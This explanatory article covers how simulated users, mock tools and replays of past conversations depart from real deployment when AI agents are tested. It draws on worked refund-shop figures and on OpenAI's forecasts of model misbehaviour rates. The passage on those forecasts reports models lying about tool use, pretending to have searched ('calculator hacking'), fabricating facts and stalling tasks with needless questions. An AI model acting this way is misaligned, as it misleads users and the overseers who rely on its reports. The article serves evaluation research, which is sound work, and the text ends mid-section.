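# Simulator validity in AI agent testing: how simulations and historical replays depart from deployment, and how to state it

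## What an agent test imitates and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps, uses software tools and often talks to the person it serves. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and handle routine office work. Developers usually test an agent on stand-ins before real people use it. A second language model may play the customer, a mock database may replace the company's records, or the agent may face a situation recorded months earlier. A simulator is any constructed stand-in of this sort, and deployment is the agent's use with real users, systems and consequences.

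No stand-in matches deployment exactly. Simulated customers may be more patient than real ones, and a mock payment system may respond instantly when the real one takes a minute. A departure is a specific difference that could change the test result. Validity is how far a test result supports a particular claim about deployment. Roboticists have long worked on the same problem, which they call the "sim-to-real gap". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that people who build language-model agents are now reinventing it.

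An invented example will help to keep the arithmetic honest. An online shop gives an agent the job of deciding refund requests. The shop receives 10,000 requests a month, and 5% of them, or 500, are ineligible under its policy. A wrong refusal costs the shop $10 and a wrong approval costs $40. No real shop supplied these figures. If the agent wrongly refuses a share *r* of the eligible requests and wrongly approves a share *a* of the ineligible ones, its errors cost each month

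9,500 × *r* × $10 + 500 × *a* × $40 = $95,000 *r* + $20,000 *a*.

An agent that approves everything therefore costs $20,000 a month, and one that refuses everything costs $95,000. A wrong approval costs four times as much as a wrong refusal, but eligible requests are so much more common that raising the wrong-refusal rate by one percentage point costs $950 a month, compared with $200 for the same increase in the wrong-approval rate.

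### The parts of a test

To test the refund agent, the shop has to imitate six things.

| Part | In the shop | In a typical test |
|---|---|---|
| User | Customers who are vague, annoyed, occasionally dishonest, and free to come back tomorrow | A language model with a short script |
| Tools and data | Live order records, the payment system, the courier's tracking page | A copied database, or a program that invents plausible replies |
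| Clock | Payments take minutes and parcels turn up mid-conversation | Tools answer at once and nothing happens between the agent's steps |
| Permissions | Large refunds need a manager's approval | The test account may do anything |
| Mix of cases | 5% of requests are ineligible | Cases that someone picked, often the hard ones |
| Grader | Some mistakes come to light weeks later, some never | A program or a language model scores each run immediately |

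Most of the attention goes to simulating the user and the tools. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated text environments, treats the two separately because a human user, unlike a database, is unpredictable, has preferences and leaves things unsaid. Small choices about the simulated user can matter a good deal. Liu and colleagues cite a study of tool calls in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones. The models generally understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language where the software expected English. A shop with Chinese-speaking customers would miss these errors in testing if every simulated customer wrote in English.

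Tests also differ in how they simulate time, which is easier to forget. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for building agent tests, contrasts two approaches. In VendingBench, where an agent manages a vending business, time advances only when the agent acts, and customers' purchases arrive in one batch each simulated morning. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test built on the ARE platform, the clock keeps running while the agent composes its answer, so the situation can change before a slow agent finishes.

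An agent with full permissions and tools on live systems would face realistic conditions, but it could leak data or make damaging changes during the test, and those are often the harms the test is meant to forecast. Developers therefore mostly mock anything that can change a record.

Grading can also make a test depart from deployment. The guide to agent evaluation from Anthropic, the AI developer, distinguishes the transcript, which is everything the agent said and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. But a grader that checks only the database can pass an agent that did nothing. In some tasks in τ-bench, a well-known test with simulated retail and airline customers, the right course is to turn the customer down and change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building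 Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones.

### Three designs

An interactive simulator lets the agent act freely and generates the consequences as the test runs. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the bank Nubank uses for its card-support agent in Brazil. The simulator creates customers, each with a manner and an objective, and writes every customer message in response to what the agent has just said. When the agent calls a tool that could change something, the simulator intercepts the call and returns an invented result. The results have to stay consistent, so a record that the agent looks up twice must not change unless something has happened in between. The conversation ends when the customer succeeds, can no longer succeed, or reaches a length limit.

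The main advantages are speed and safety. Nubank ran a batch of 100 conversations in under ten minutes on average, and tried 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 conversations without exposing a customer to any of them. The time per agent version also fell, from 21.2 days for an older agent to 4.4 days for its successor, so some of the saving probably came from experience.

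A historical replay places the agent in a recorded situation and scores what it does there. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Mind2Web, in which an agent sees a stored snapshot of a real website and chooses an action, and the grader compares that choice with a human annotator's. The website never responds to the action. Replays take few resources to run, give every agent identical inputs, and use cases that really happened. The refund shop could take last March's requests and ask a new agent to decide each one. But if the agent does something the record does not contain, such as asking the customer for a photograph, the replay cannot show what would happen next, because the customer's recorded next message answers a different question.

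The mixed design starts from a recorded conversation and continues it with a new agent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept the opening of each conversation (the prefix) fixed, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and scored only that reply. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, go further with recorded coding sessions. They keep the user's opening request, then have a simulated user, built from the recording, respond to whatever the new agent does. The recording supplies a realistic mix of cases, which is hard to invent, and the generated part lets the agent depart from the record.

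All three are alternatives to the live trial, or A/B test, which randomly assigns real users to different versions of the agent. A live trial measures deployment directly, but the agent's mistakes affect real customers while it runs. A controlled study with recruited participants avoids that, but *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes that recruiting people for every evaluation is costly and that comparisons are hard to repeat.

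### The gap between test and deployment

Write V_sim(A) for agent A's average score in the test and V_real(A) for its average on the same score in deployment. The gap is

G(A) = V_sim(A) − V_real(A).

Liu and colleagues use this definition and credit it to earlier work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) reviews. When a higher score is better, a positive gap means that the test overstates the agent's performance. Nubank's data include a case where simulation understated it. Alcobaça and colleagues applied the same automatic graders to real and simulated conversations with four past versions of an agent, and one version had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production.

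Running more tests reduces sampling error but doesn't make the simulation more like deployment. If a refund agent errs in 2% of 1,000 simulated requests, the sampling uncertainty is roughly 0.9 percentage points either way. With a million requests, it would fall to about 0.03 points. But if the simulated customers never lie, both tests estimate the error rate only for honest customers.

The gap also depends on the agent, and this complicates comparisons. For two agents A and B,

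V_sim(B) − V_sim(A) = [V_real(B) − V_real(A)] + [G(B) − G(A)].

A simulator can rank the wrong agent first if it overstates agent B's performance more than agent A's, even if both overstatements are small. If it overstates both by the same amount, the difference between their scores is still correct.

### Four claims a test may have to support

People ask quite different things of a test result, and the demands on the simulator differ accordingly.

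One transcript can establish that a fault exists, provided that the simulator did not cause the failure, for example by returning a nonsensical order record. Nubank's screening found failed tool calls and a server set-up that lacked the component for reading tool calls. The simulated customers did not have to be typical of Brazilian cardholders for the screening to find these faults.

**Agent B beats agent A.** For this claim to hold, the gap between test and deployment results must differ between the two agents by less than their real performance does, or the difference must at least not favor the worse agent. This condition is often met even when the absolute scores are wrong. *Ready from Day 1* (2026) reports that a simulator used to compare forecasting methods got the size of their errors wrong but still reproduced the main ranking found on real data. Nubank's simulator correctly identified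 the best and worst of the four versions but swapped the middle two. Even a faultless comparison on fixed requests can disagree with a live trial. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) constructs a case in which the better model's users move on to harder tasks, which lowers its average.

**A claim that a rate is x per cent** requires the gap between test and deployment to be small. Williams and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare their method with OpenAI's older tests, they were right 92% of the time, against 54% for the older tests. Their forecasts of the rates were less dependable. In "calculator hacking", a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it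 had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their test set-up and the production system. Such differences can make a forecast rate badly wrong without hiding the behaviour. The same method, applied in retrospect to GPT-5.1, would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release.

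The most demanding claim is that **a harm will not occur**, and no finite test can prove it. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. More runs will not reveal a harm that depends on something the simulator lacks.

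The refund shop example shows how a single departure affects these claims. Suppose its test contains 500 eligible and 500 ineligible requests because the developers wanted plenty of hard cases. Suppose also that the test is otherwise realistic and that two agents perform as follows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible requests wrongly refused | 1% | 5% |
| Ineligible requests wrongly approved | 20% | 4% |
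| Overall error rate in the test | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Overall error rate in deployment | 1.95% | 4.95% |
| Monthly cost of errors in deployment | $4,950 | $5,550 |

B wins the test comfortably but would be the worse choice for the shop, on both errors and cost. The test's overall error rate for A is more than five times too high. The developers can easily correct both mistakes by reweighting the two kinds of request to the real 95:5 mix. The faults the test uncovered are real whatever the mix. The lopsided mix is also better for testing the claim that the agent never refunds an item the customer did not buy. Five hundred ineligible requests without such a refund would put the upper bound on the rate of these refunds near 0.6% of ineligible requests. A realistic sample of 1,000 would contain only 50 ineligible requests, so the same result would give a bound of about 6%.

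A mock payment system might confirm every refund at once, while the real one sometimes takes a minute, and an agent that doesn't wait long enough sends the refund again. The test may still show which of the two agents is better if both handle waiting equally well, but it can't support a claim that customers never receive double refunds. Reweighting doesn't help here, because the test contains no delayed refunds to reweight. Nubank's simulator has this limitation by design, and Alcobaça and colleagues list backend behaviour, latency, persistent state and side effects as untested.

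### Verification and validation

Simulation engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether the simulator runs as its designers intended, from validation, which is checking whether it matches reality closely enough for a stated use. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, adds that a model built to answer several questions needs validating for each of them. The US Department of Defense's instruction on modelling and simulation (DoD, 2024) also ties validation to a "specific intended use".

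For the refund shop, verification would include checking that a refund changes the mock balance exactly once and that simulated customers stick to their scripts. A simulator can pass all such checks and still mislead. If the designers asked for talkative customers and the program produces them, the program works as designed, and validation means checking whether real customers talk that much. At Nubank, customers used at most 50 words in 89.0% of real conversations, but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. Whether this difference matters depends on the use. It would be serious for estimating how well the agent handles terse requests, but probably harmless for finding a broken tool call.

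Validation in this sense requires real data, but researchers often rely on weaker evidence. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers from a related field, which uses language models to simulate social groups, and found that 15 relied solely on subjective judgements, typically of whether the behaviour looked believable.

Sargent advises setting the acceptable range of accuracy before building the simulator, or very early on. That range usually depends on the decision being made. Suppose the shop's human staff make refund errors worth $8,000 a month, and a realistic simulator puts agent A's errors at $4,950. Even if the simulator understated A's costs by $3,000, replacing the staff with A would still reduce the cost of errors. But the estimates for A and B differ by only $600, so a $1,000 error in just one of them could reverse the choice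 between the two agents.

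## Replaying past conversations with a new agent

When a new agent asks for a photograph where the old one asked for an order number, the log contains no reply to the new question, so nobody knows whether the customer would have sent a photograph or given up.

How the new agent would have done in those conversations is a counterfactual question. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) work through such questions for search advertising in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, and point out that plain replay gives the right answer if the evaluator knows every step between the changed component and the measured result. An image classifier meets this condition, because an old photograph with a known label does not react to the classifier's guess. A single refund decision would too, if the shop has since established which of last March's requests were eligible. But if the result depends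 on what the customer does next, the condition is not met, because the evaluator has no formula for the customer's response.

Researchers call the general task off-policy evaluation, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Its classical methods predate language-model agents and work well under conditions that agent logs seldom meet.

### Keeping only the matching turns

The simplest remedy is to discard every logged case in which the new agent would have acted differently. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, did this for the news stories on Yahoo's front page. For each logged visit *i*, let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the visitor clicked on the story and 0 if not. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the new system would have shown the same story and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the click rate among the matching visits:

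V̂ = Σ *m*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ.

If the old system picked stories uniformly at random, this estimate approaches the true click rate of any fixed new system as the log grows. The method needs a lot of data because, with *K* stories to choose from, only about one visit in *K* matches. Yahoo had about 20 stories available at any moment and some 40 million logged events, which leaves about 2 million matches. The resulting daily estimates were very close to the click rates of a system serving real readers.

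Without the random choice, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the shop's log comes from agent A, which wrongly refused 1% of eligible requests and wrongly approved 20% of ineligible ones. The shop wants to evaluate a new agent that approves everything, and it discovers a wrong approval only after paying. Of the month's 10,000 requests, A approved 9,505, of which 100 were ineligible. The new agent's decisions match A's only in those 9,505 cases, so the estimated share of wrong approvals is 1.1%. The true share is 5%, because the new agent would approve all 500 ineligible requests, including the 400 that A refused and that matching therefore leaves out.

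### Weighting the logged turns

The old agent's choices need not be equally likely, provided that the evaluator knows how likely each one was. Write π_old(*a*|*x*) for the probability that the old agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and π_new(*a*|*x*) for the new agent's. Importance weighting, which Bottou and colleagues use, counts each logged result in proportion to how much more often the new agent would have produced it:

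V̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = π_new(*a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ) / π_old(*a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ).

For the shop, this means deliberately approving some of the requests that A would refuse, say a random tenth. The shop then pays about 40 more ineligible requests, and each counts ten times in the estimate because it had a one in ten chance of approval. The estimate becomes (100 + 40 × 10) / 10,000 = 5%, which is correct. The experiment costs the shop about $1,500 a month in extra errors. The estimate is also noisier than its 10,000 cases suggest, since most of it comes from those 40 requests. Random selection alone could put it anywhere from about 3.8% to 6.2%.

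Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Bing. They randomly varied the threshold that an advertisement must pass to appear prominently, collected 22 million pages of search results over five weeks, and estimated what lowering the threshold by about 18% would do. A live test of the lower threshold closely matched the estimate. But they asked only how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", so the estimate doesn't account for people who change their habits after months of a new policy.

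Weighting cannot recover the effect of an action the old agent never took, and if the old agent took it very rarely, a handful of cases get enormous weights. Bottou and colleagues drop those cases and calculate how large the resulting error could be. When that possible error is the main source of uncertainty, the evaluator needs wider randomisation, because collecting more of the same log will not help much.

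Language-model agents fit this scheme badly. Two models rarely write the same sentence, so the evaluator has to group replies into a few kinds of action, such as "asks for a photo" or "refuses". The old agent's probabilities of choosing each kind are usually unknown too. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reduced a health coach's choices to which tool it used, if any, and whether it answered briefly or at length. They had to estimate the old agent's probabilities with a fitted model. Their results suggested that using a tool at every turn would be better for users on average, but would harm those with low health literacy and high self-confidence. The study had only seven students and 280 rated turns, so this finding is at most a hypothesis to test. Ozolcer and Bae make no claim about the value of whole conversations.

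### Why long conversations are harder

The log of a past conversation stays valid only as long as the new agent makes the same choices as the old one. Suppose the two agents choose the same kind of action with 70% probability, independently on each turn. The chance that they agree on all of the first five turns is 0.7⁵ = 0.168, so only about 17% of five-turn logs remain usable. For ten-turn logs, the share is under 3%.

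Weighting runs into the same trouble, because the weight of a whole conversation is the product of the weights of its turns:

*w* = ∏ₜ π_new(*a*ₜ|*h*ₜ) / π_old(*a*ₜ|*h*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ is everything said before turn *t*. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and they name dialogue systems among the applications at risk. They also offer some relief. If both agents handle a stretch of the conversation by the same routine, its ratios equal one and drop out. Two refund agents with the same identity check would differ only in the turns around it.

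The surviving cases are also unrepresentative. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman et al., 2018) tried to evaluate a computer-generated treatment policy for sepsis from hospital records. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Those patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 time intervals, against 13 for patients overall. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The patients who matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with. Similarly, conversations on which two refund agents agree throughout would probably be short and easy.

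Some recent work trains a model to generate new replies instead of reusing the recorded ones. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does this partly to avoid estimating the probability ratios. But a simulated user trained on logs can reproduce the old agent's success rate even when it is talking to a new agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A shopper buys one product 80% of the time when an agent recommends it, and another 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a sale. Suppose a developer labels those conversations by whether they ended in a sale, and trains the simulated user to act out the label. A new agent that always recommends the first product should sell 80% of the time, but the simulation still gives 50%.

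The problem is using a label that depends on how the old agent behaved. The label "ended up frustrated" also depends on this when the old agent's poor answers caused the frustration. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend labeling traits the user had before the conversation began, such as low patience, or the user's state judged only from what has happened so far.

### OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations

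Williams and colleagues avoid the missing reply by stopping before they need it. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with a released model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply in a set-up that resembles the production system.
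3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The user's messages in the prefix still respond to the old model's replies, so the new model might never have reached that point in the conversation. But the conversation makes sense up to the reply the grader scores.

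The study used roughly 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out enterprise accounts, outside software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe mainly ordinary consumer chat. GPT-5 graded 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to "confirmation hacking" (asking needless questions to put off a task). Because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, a close match shows that the replay resembled deployment, but not that the grader was right.

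The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until a day later, so knowledge of the results could not have shaped the new forecasts, but they came too late to inform the release decision. The system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's safety report on the next model, again includes pre-release estimates on production-like traffic.

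### How accurate the forecasts were

The replay correctly predicted the direction of larger changes in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 (54%). All 13 cases concern disallowed content and are pooled from three releases, with only four from GPT-5.4. In five cases the replay was right and the older tests were not, and the reverse never happened. Three of those five concern extremism, where the older tests found no violations by any model and so could not show a change. That is a real weakness of the older tests, but because most of the replay's advantage comes from this one category, the comparison is narrower than the percentages suggest.

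A harder baseline for the forecasts of actual rates was to reuse the previous model's rate, as if nothing had changed. The figures below, from Williams and colleagues, are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate ("nothing changes") | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
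| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. Its estimate for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change from the old rate would have given an estimate only about three times too low.

To compare the methods overall, the researchers chose a score in advance. For a forecast rate *p* and an observed rate *q*, the penalty is

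−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* = *q* and grows quickly when a forecast puts a common behaviour far too low. The replay beat the "nothing changes" forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better. The large gain on lies about tools and the large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

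The average hides a difference between large and small changes. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer than the "nothing changes" prediction in 8 of 11 categories; where it changed less, the replay was closer in 3 of 9. Predicting no change is hard to beat when little changes, but a developer can never use that prediction to learn that a behaviour is about to become more common.

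The replay did better than rate estimates built from the older tests in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, and say the result should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. Forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of these behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would correlate well.

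### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the test set-up differs from the production system, or because users of the new model write different things from users of the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once it was in use. Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate on conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, *r*(5.4→5.4) for its rate on its own, and *r*(5.4) for its real rate. Then

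*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the prefix error, because its two rates come from the same model in the same set-up and only the conversations differ. The second factor is the environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the set-up differs. One factor can be above 1 and the other below it, so the overall forecast may be good only because the two errors offset each other.

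The largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 in practice. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated replies in the replays and the production version, which they have since fixed. Tools whose contents change, such as web search, are a more lasting problem. For coding agents, OpenAI has tried using another model to imitate them.

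A company that already has an agent can easily check its replay set-up before trusting it to test a new one. The refund shop, for example, can replay its current agent on that agent's own recent conversations. If the replay gives twice the real rate of wrong refusals, the set-up is at fault, because neither the agent nor the customers have changed.

Evaluators may also reduce prefix error by using only the latest traffic. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so not all of that variation came from users.

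### What a single reply leaves out

If a replay stops after one reply, the new agent never has to continue a conversation that contains its own earlier replies. Suppose an agent misstates the refund policy in 1% of replies when the conversation so far is free of that mistake, but in 50% of replies immediately after making it, because it tends to repeat what it said. If the old agent never made this mistake, none of the recorded conversations contain it, and the replay gives a rate of 1%. In long real conversations, the rate would climb to nearly 2%. The replay also doesn't show how the customer responds to the new agent. A polite request for a photograph may get the grader's top score even if a third of the customers who receive it leave.

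Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This is some evidence that leaving out later turns did little harm in their setting, but that setting was an easy case. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive models from one developer in the same chat product, and nine of the 20 misbehaviours changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between them. Users probably answered the two models in much the same way, so simulating later turns made little difference. The graders also looked only at the final reply, which works better for detecting a fabricated fact than a harm that builds up over a conversation. Simulated users also make mistakes, which could cancel the benefit of simulating more turns.

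If a shop replaces a chatbot that can only quote the returns policy with an agent that can pay refunds, customers will ask for things that nobody asked the chatbot, and they will argue when the agent refuses. Williams and colleagues themselves warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do.

One compromise is to continue from the recorded prefix with generated replies. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save the complete state of the agent and its tools at important points in a conversation, then restart from each point several times with deliberately different user replies. This can uncover failures that depend on an unusual reply, and it avoids regenerating the same opening. Because the replies are chosen for variety, the share of branches that fail does not estimate how often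 real conversations fail.

### Rare failures and public conversations

A replay sampled evenly from ordinary traffic measures rare events poorly. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and estimates become unreliable well before behaviours are that rare. For example, the forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies, or two or three cases in 200,000 conversations. The actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

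Looking for unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data. When Williams and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's real traffic, they assumed their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. To be confident of ten appearances, they needed to expect about 20, a rate of roughly 1 in 35,000. The audit found nothing new, but it could easily have missed a rarer kind.

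Importance weighting is more useful here than it was for old logs, because the evaluator now controls the sampling and knows the probabilities. Suppose a failure occurs only when users ask to delete an account, which happens in one conversation in 1,000, and the agent fails in one of every 1,000 such conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would contain one failure on average. A sample of 10,000 deletion requests would contain about ten, and dividing the failure rate in that sample by 1,000 gives the overall rate of one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the model's replies, to estimate how often a single prompt leads to a harmful answer without generating billions of replies. Both approaches need prompts that can trigger the failure, and old conversations may contain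 none if the danger comes from a tool that the old agent lacked.

Developers keep their conversation logs private, so outside auditors cannot replay them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

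An auditor could use this method to tell common misbehaviours from rare ones, but should hesitate to use it to rank two similar models. Auditors usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Forecasts based on WildChat may also be more accurate for OpenAI's models, because its users were talking to ChatGPT. Nobody has yet shown that they are equally accurate for other companies' models.

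## How simulated users differ from real people

In most agent tests that continue past one reply, a language model plays the user. Some real users will try to exploit an agent, which raises separate problems, but simulated customers also differ from honest people with ordinary requests. Two studies from 2026 measured this difference by having people and models play the same customers.

### How a language model plays a customer

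τ-bench, the test with simulated retail and airline customers, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each comes with a brief for the simulated customer, which the agent does not see. One brief describes a man who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no keyboard with all the features he wants, he will exchange only the thermostat. The brief also gives him a name, a postcode, an order number and a personality: he is detail-oriented and wants to settle everything in one go.

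The conversation then runs as follows.

1. The simulating model reads the brief and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message.
2. The agent replies, or looks up and changes records in a mock database under the shop's policies.
3. These steps repeat until the simulating model writes a stop marker instead of a message.
4. A program awards 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain all the information the task required. Otherwise it awards 0.

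Other simulated users similarly have a goal, a stopping rule, some general instructions and sometimes a persona. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) told a model simulating a clothes shopper that real users are usually not verbose, and that it should quit if it felt overly annoyed. Models often follow such instructions poorly.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 US residents and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

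The researchers compared behaviour on four dimensions: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user asks for or expresses certainty, and how the user reacts to errors. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant gave only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, courteous sentences, specified the item, the order and the refund method, and finished in three turns.

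For each behaviour, the match between a simulator's average *M* and the human average *H* is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

which equals 100 when the averages are the same. A simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 67, and so does one that does it half as often. Applying the formula to some of the published averages gives these approximate matches for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o | Match |
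|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The last row belongs to the error-reaction dimension, but the counts cover every turn, including those that didn't follow an agent mistake. They show that GPT-4o changes its approach more often than people do, but not that it does so in response to errors.

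The User-Sim Index is the mean of six scores out of 100. Four measure how closely the simulator matches people, on average, on the behavioural dimensions. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator follow those with people across five levels of task difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent follow people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with one another, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

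About two-thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from communication style and ratings. An evaluator who mainly wants to estimate an agent's success rate should therefore look at the separate scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes (60.3), but the agent's success rates with it were closer to those with people than its rates with any other simulator were. They differed from the human rates by about as much as the groups of participants differed from each other.

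The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when the users were real people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who volunteer everything, keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes and never become really frustrated.

The models also generally rated the agent higher than the participants did when they filled in the same questionnaire after each conversation. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for its overall performance, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task. τ-bench's automatic score also differed from the participants' judgments. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a score of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.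 The participants aren't necessarily right in these cases, since a customer may well be satisfied with a refund that the policy forbids.

### How the success rate depends on the user

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all of τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This gap of nearly 9 points is large enough to reverse many comparisons between agents tested with different simulated customers. Part of the gap may arise because Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training.

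They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the whole retail set five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and took three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

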